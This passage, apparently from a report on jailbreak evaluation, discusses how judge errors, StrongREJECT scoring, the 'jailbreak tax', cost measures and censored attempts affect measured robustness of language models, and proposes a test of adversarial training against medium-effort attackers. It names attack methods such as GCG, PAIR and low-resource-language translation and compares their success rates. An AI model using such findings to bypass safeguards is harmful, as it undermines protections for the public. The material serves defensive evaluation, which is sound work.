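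In one of the audit's comparisons, on a model with a billion parameters, Best-of-N had the highest success rate of the attacks before correction for judge errors and the lowest afterwards. It makes thousands of tries, and each one gives the judge another chance to make a mistake. Hughes and colleagues checked flagged answers by hand, so their own figures are less likely to be inflated by such mistakes, though they counted incomplete answers as successes if the information was relevant.

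A judge's errors can also change which model looks safest. *Systematic Evaluation of Adversarial Jailbreaking Attacks and Defenses* scored its seven models twice. The first judge counted an answer as a success if it was long enough and contained none of a list of refusal phrases. Llama 3.1 8B had the highest ASR under this judge, at 40.8%. Under the second judge, a language model that read the content, its ASR was 18.4%, the second lowest of the seven. Much of the gap arose because the list of phrases used straight apostrophes, while Llama 3.1 had written at least 49 of its refusals with curly ones. The second judge may also count too many answers as harmful. Nobody has fully validated it against human ratings, and a preliminary check by a non-expert found much lower rates of harm.

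A judge can be equally accurate on two equally vulnerable models and still make one look more robust. Chouldechova and colleagues describe two models that both give harmful answers half the time, and a judge that classifies about 80% of each model's answers correctly. The measured rate of harmful answers can still be 46% for one model and 60% for the other, if the judge tends to miss harmful answers from the first and flag harmless ones from the second. Adversarial training changes how a model words its replies, and circuit breakers make it produce nonsense, so testers have to check the judge's accuracy separately on the model before and after training, including which kinds of errors it makes.

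### Would the answer help an attacker?

Some answers avoid refusing but contain nothing of use. StrongREJECT, which came out in 2024, tries to allow for this by scoring how specific and how convincing an answer is. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, give its formula as

$$z = (1-r)\,\frac{s+c-2}{8}$$

where $r$ is 1 for a refusal and 0 otherwise, and $s$ and $c$ are ratings from 1 to 5 for specificity and convincingness. A refusal scores 0, a perfect answer scores 1, and a fluent but vague answer with $s=2$ and $c=4$ scores 0.5.

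For some attacks, the measured success rate depends heavily on how the answers are graded. Nguyen and colleagues translated harmful requests into languages with little text online, such as Zulu and Scots Gaelic, and sent them to three small models. Searching the answers for refusal phrases gave a success rate of 96%, while a language model following StrongREJECT's instructions gave 2.7%. They read 50 of one model's answers and found that 31 only translated the request back into English.

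StrongREJECT's ratings still measure how an answer looks. A recipe with invented quantities can be specific and convincing, and a judge without expert knowledge may give it full marks. Testers can get closer to the truth by asking a jailbroken model questions with known answers, such as hard problems in science or mathematics, and comparing its score with the normal one. Researchers call the loss the jailbreak tax:

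$$\text{tax} = 1-\frac{\text{accuracy under the jailbreak}}{\text{normal accuracy}}$$

By this formula, the two disguises that Anthropic tried on Claude Opus 4 carried taxes of 56% and 34% on science questions. The jailbroken DeepSeek-V4-Pro kept nearly all of its ability. An ASR of 90% against Claude with the first disguise might therefore be less useful to an attacker than an ASR of 60% against DeepSeek, if both models were equally capable before the jailbreak.

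The jailbreak tax is measured on questions with known answers, which are usually harmless, so it may not match the damage on harmful ones. A jailbreak might damage a model's chemistry more or less than its algebra. Adversarial training that fails to lower the ASR could still help by forcing attackers into clumsier disguises with a higher tax, which a count of refusals would miss.

### Hours, dollars, queries and compute

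A success rate at a fixed number of attempts also does not measure the resources each attempt takes. Researchers have measured these resources in four units, each of which leaves something out.

| Unit | What it measures well | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Expert hours | Human ingenuity | The testers' earlier experience and tools |
| Dollars | Whether an attacker can afford it | Usually the attacker's own time, and the cost of building the method |
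| Queries | How exposed the attacker is to monitoring and bans | Preparation on other models |
| Compute | The relative cost of automated attacks | Human ideas, accounts and bans |

AISI reports hours and FAR.AI reports dollars, which measure different things and don't convert easily into each other. Robustness against a medium-effort attacker should be measured in whichever resource the attacker would run out of first. AISI's automated attack on Anthropic's classifiers, for example, cost little money but needed far more queries than such an attacker could send before running out of accounts.

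*Risk Under Pressure* (Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues, 2026) argues for measuring robustness by the compute an attack needs. It counts the calculations that the target, the judge and any attacker model perform, and reports how many an attack needs on average to break half of the requests. This puts very different attacks on one scale, such as GCG, which tests 128 candidate suffixes at each step, and a template attack, which just wraps the request in a ready-made jailbreak.

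One of their comparisons is directly relevant to adversarial training. It compares Qwen3-4B, a small open model, with SafeRL, a version given extra safety training on jailbreaks written in ordinary language. The attacks had ten queries per request. The table gives compute in trillions of calculations.

| Attack | Compute to break half: original | SafeRL | ASR within ten queries: original | SafeRL |
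|---|---|---|---|---|
| Templates | 21.2 | 24.5 | 86% | 83% |
| PAIR | 31.3 | 44.8 | 98% | 75% |
| GCG | Not reached | 189 | 36% | 67% |

The training made PAIR 43% and templates 16% more expensive, but it made the model easier to break with GCG. Ehghaghi and colleagues attribute this to GCG being unlike anything in the training. The cost of an attack also differed about fivefold between the best- and worst-protected kinds of harm.

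The amounts of compute involved are less impressive than these percentages. A single data-centre chip can perform 45 trillion calculations in about a second, so neither version would hinder an attacker with a rented chip. Compute is useful for comparing automated attacks and for tracking whether a defence is improving. It is much less useful for predicting whether a medium-effort attacker will give up, and Ehghaghi and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test attacks designed around a particular defence.

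### Attempts that end without success

Many attempts to jailbreak a well-defended model end because the attacker runs out of time or money. These failures show only that a jailbreak would take more time or money than the attacker had, and they are easy to mishandle.

Suppose five people each have 20 hours to break a model. Three succeed, after 4, 9 and 15 hours, and two run out of time. Averaging only the successes gives 9.3 hours, which makes the model look weaker than it is. Counting the two failures as 20 hours each gives 13.6, which is still too low because those two would have needed longer. The median is 15 hours however much longer they would have needed. If the chance of success is the same in every hour, the best estimate of the average is the total time all five spent divided by the number of successes, or 68/3, which is about 23 hours.

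In Li and colleagues' 2024 tests, human attackers took an average of 17 minutes to break latent adversarial training, but that average covers only the successful attacks. On a quarter of the requests, nobody succeeded within the time limit.

If no attacker succeeds, the test gives a lower limit on the average effort needed. If the rate of success per hour is constant, $T$ hours of failure give 95% confidence that the average time to success is at least about $T/3$ hours. Testers of Anthropic's newest classifier design worked for about 1,736 hours without finding a universal jailbreak, which by this rule implies an average of at least about 580 hours. But those hours came from many people of varying skill, and an expert who kept learning might succeed much sooner. FAR.AI used the same reasoning to set a minimum price for breaking the models that withstood its attacks.

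Ehghaghi and colleagues record an attack's cost as infinite when it doesn't break half of the requests within ten queries. This can mislead. For example, GCG's cost against the original Qwen3-4B is infinite by this rule, although GCG broke 36% of the requests. A graph showing the share of requests or testers that had succeeded at each level of effort, up to where the test stopped, avoids this problem.

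### Grading jailbreaks and scoring models

Companies also need to decide how urgently to fix a reported jailbreak. *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* (Ferreira, 2026) describes a severity scale that the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for the leading AI developers, proposed in November. The scale grades a jailbreak by how much capability it gives an attacker, how wide its scope is and how easy it is to deploy. It is modelled on CVSS, the standard system for rating the severity of software flaws. Anthropic had published an early draft of its own severity framework when it brought Claude Fable 5 back into service.

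A scale like this captures differences that an ASR does not. An ASR counts a trick that gets one crude answer about explosives and a universal jailbreak for designing pathogens as one success each, but only the second is an emergency. However, the scale grades jailbreaks that have already been found, so it does not measure how hard the next one will be to find. Finding a jailbreak can be much harder than using it, since an expert may spend 100 hours developing a prompt that someone else can paste in ten seconds.

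The Safety Index, from the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis, scores whole models instead. According to the company's *Toward a safer future* (1 December 2026), the index combines five tests, one of which checks whether refusals hold under common jailbreak techniques. The index also includes harmless questions about the same subjects. The score is a weighted average of the share of harmful requests a model refuses and the share of harmless ones it answers, with more weight on refusals. A model therefore can't get the top score by refusing everything.

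Anyone interested in jailbreaks needs to see the refusal rate on harmful requests separately from the answer rate on harmless ones, because a combined score can hide large differences in how many harmful requests get through. If refusals counted for two-thirds of the score, a model that refused 90% of harmful requests and answered 95% of harmless ones would get 91.7%. So would a model that refused 99% and answered 77%. The first would suit most customers better, but it would let through ten times as many harmful requests.

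The index is also a poor measure of robustness to adaptive attackers, because Artificial Analysis has left more sophisticated techniques for later versions. It tests commercial models through their developers' own services and open models without any safety classifiers. This fairly represents what an attacker would face in each case, but a difference in score may not come from the models' training.

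### A test for the medium-effort attacker

None of these measures directly tests whether adversarial training stops a medium-effort attacker. A developer could do so by combining the better parts of the existing studies:

1. Fix the budget in advance, for example 24 hours of work, $2,000 and five accounts per attacker, with the usual monitoring and bans switched on.
2. Prepare two versions of the model that differ only in the adversarial training, and put the same classifiers around both. Repeat the comparison without the classifiers, to see what the training achieves alone.
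3. Keep whole families of attacks out of training and development, and use them for a first, cheap check.
4. Recruit people with a range of skill, assign each at random to one version, and don't tell them which. Give them a set of related questions that a real project would raise, and let them change their approach after every reply.
5. Run automated attackers on the same budget, including the strongest open model available, and let them learn from the replies too.
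6. Have people who don't know which version produced an answer read every answer that the judge flags and a random sample of the rest.
7. Send both versions ordinary requests and harmless ones that look harmful, and report how many each refuses.
8. Report the share of attackers who succeeded at each level of effort, and treat those who ran out of budget as unfinished.

Such a test would be expensive but feasible. If none of 60 people broke the trained version, the developer could be 95% confident that fewer than about 5% of similar attackers would succeed. At 24 hours each, the 60 people would work 1,440 hours in total, fewer than Anthropic's testers spent on its newest classifiers. An outside group couldn't do it alone, because only the developer has a version of the model without the training.

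Comparing the trained model with an untrained version shows how much the training helped. If half of the attackers break the untrained model and a tenth break the trained one, the training has stopped most of those who would otherwise have succeeded. If half break each model, the training has achieved nothing against this attacker, however well the trained model does on a list of old prompts. Testing with harmless requests shows whether the training has merely made the model more reluctant to answer.

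Testing should continue after the first jailbreak. The developer can train on the attacks found so far, then let the same attackers continue with their notes and measure how long the next success takes. If it takes ten minutes, the patch only blocked a particular wording, but if it takes another three days, the patch probably removed a more general weakness. The developer should also rerun old attacks on every later release. This would have caught the old jailbreak that Struppek and colleagues used against DeepSeek-V4-Pro.
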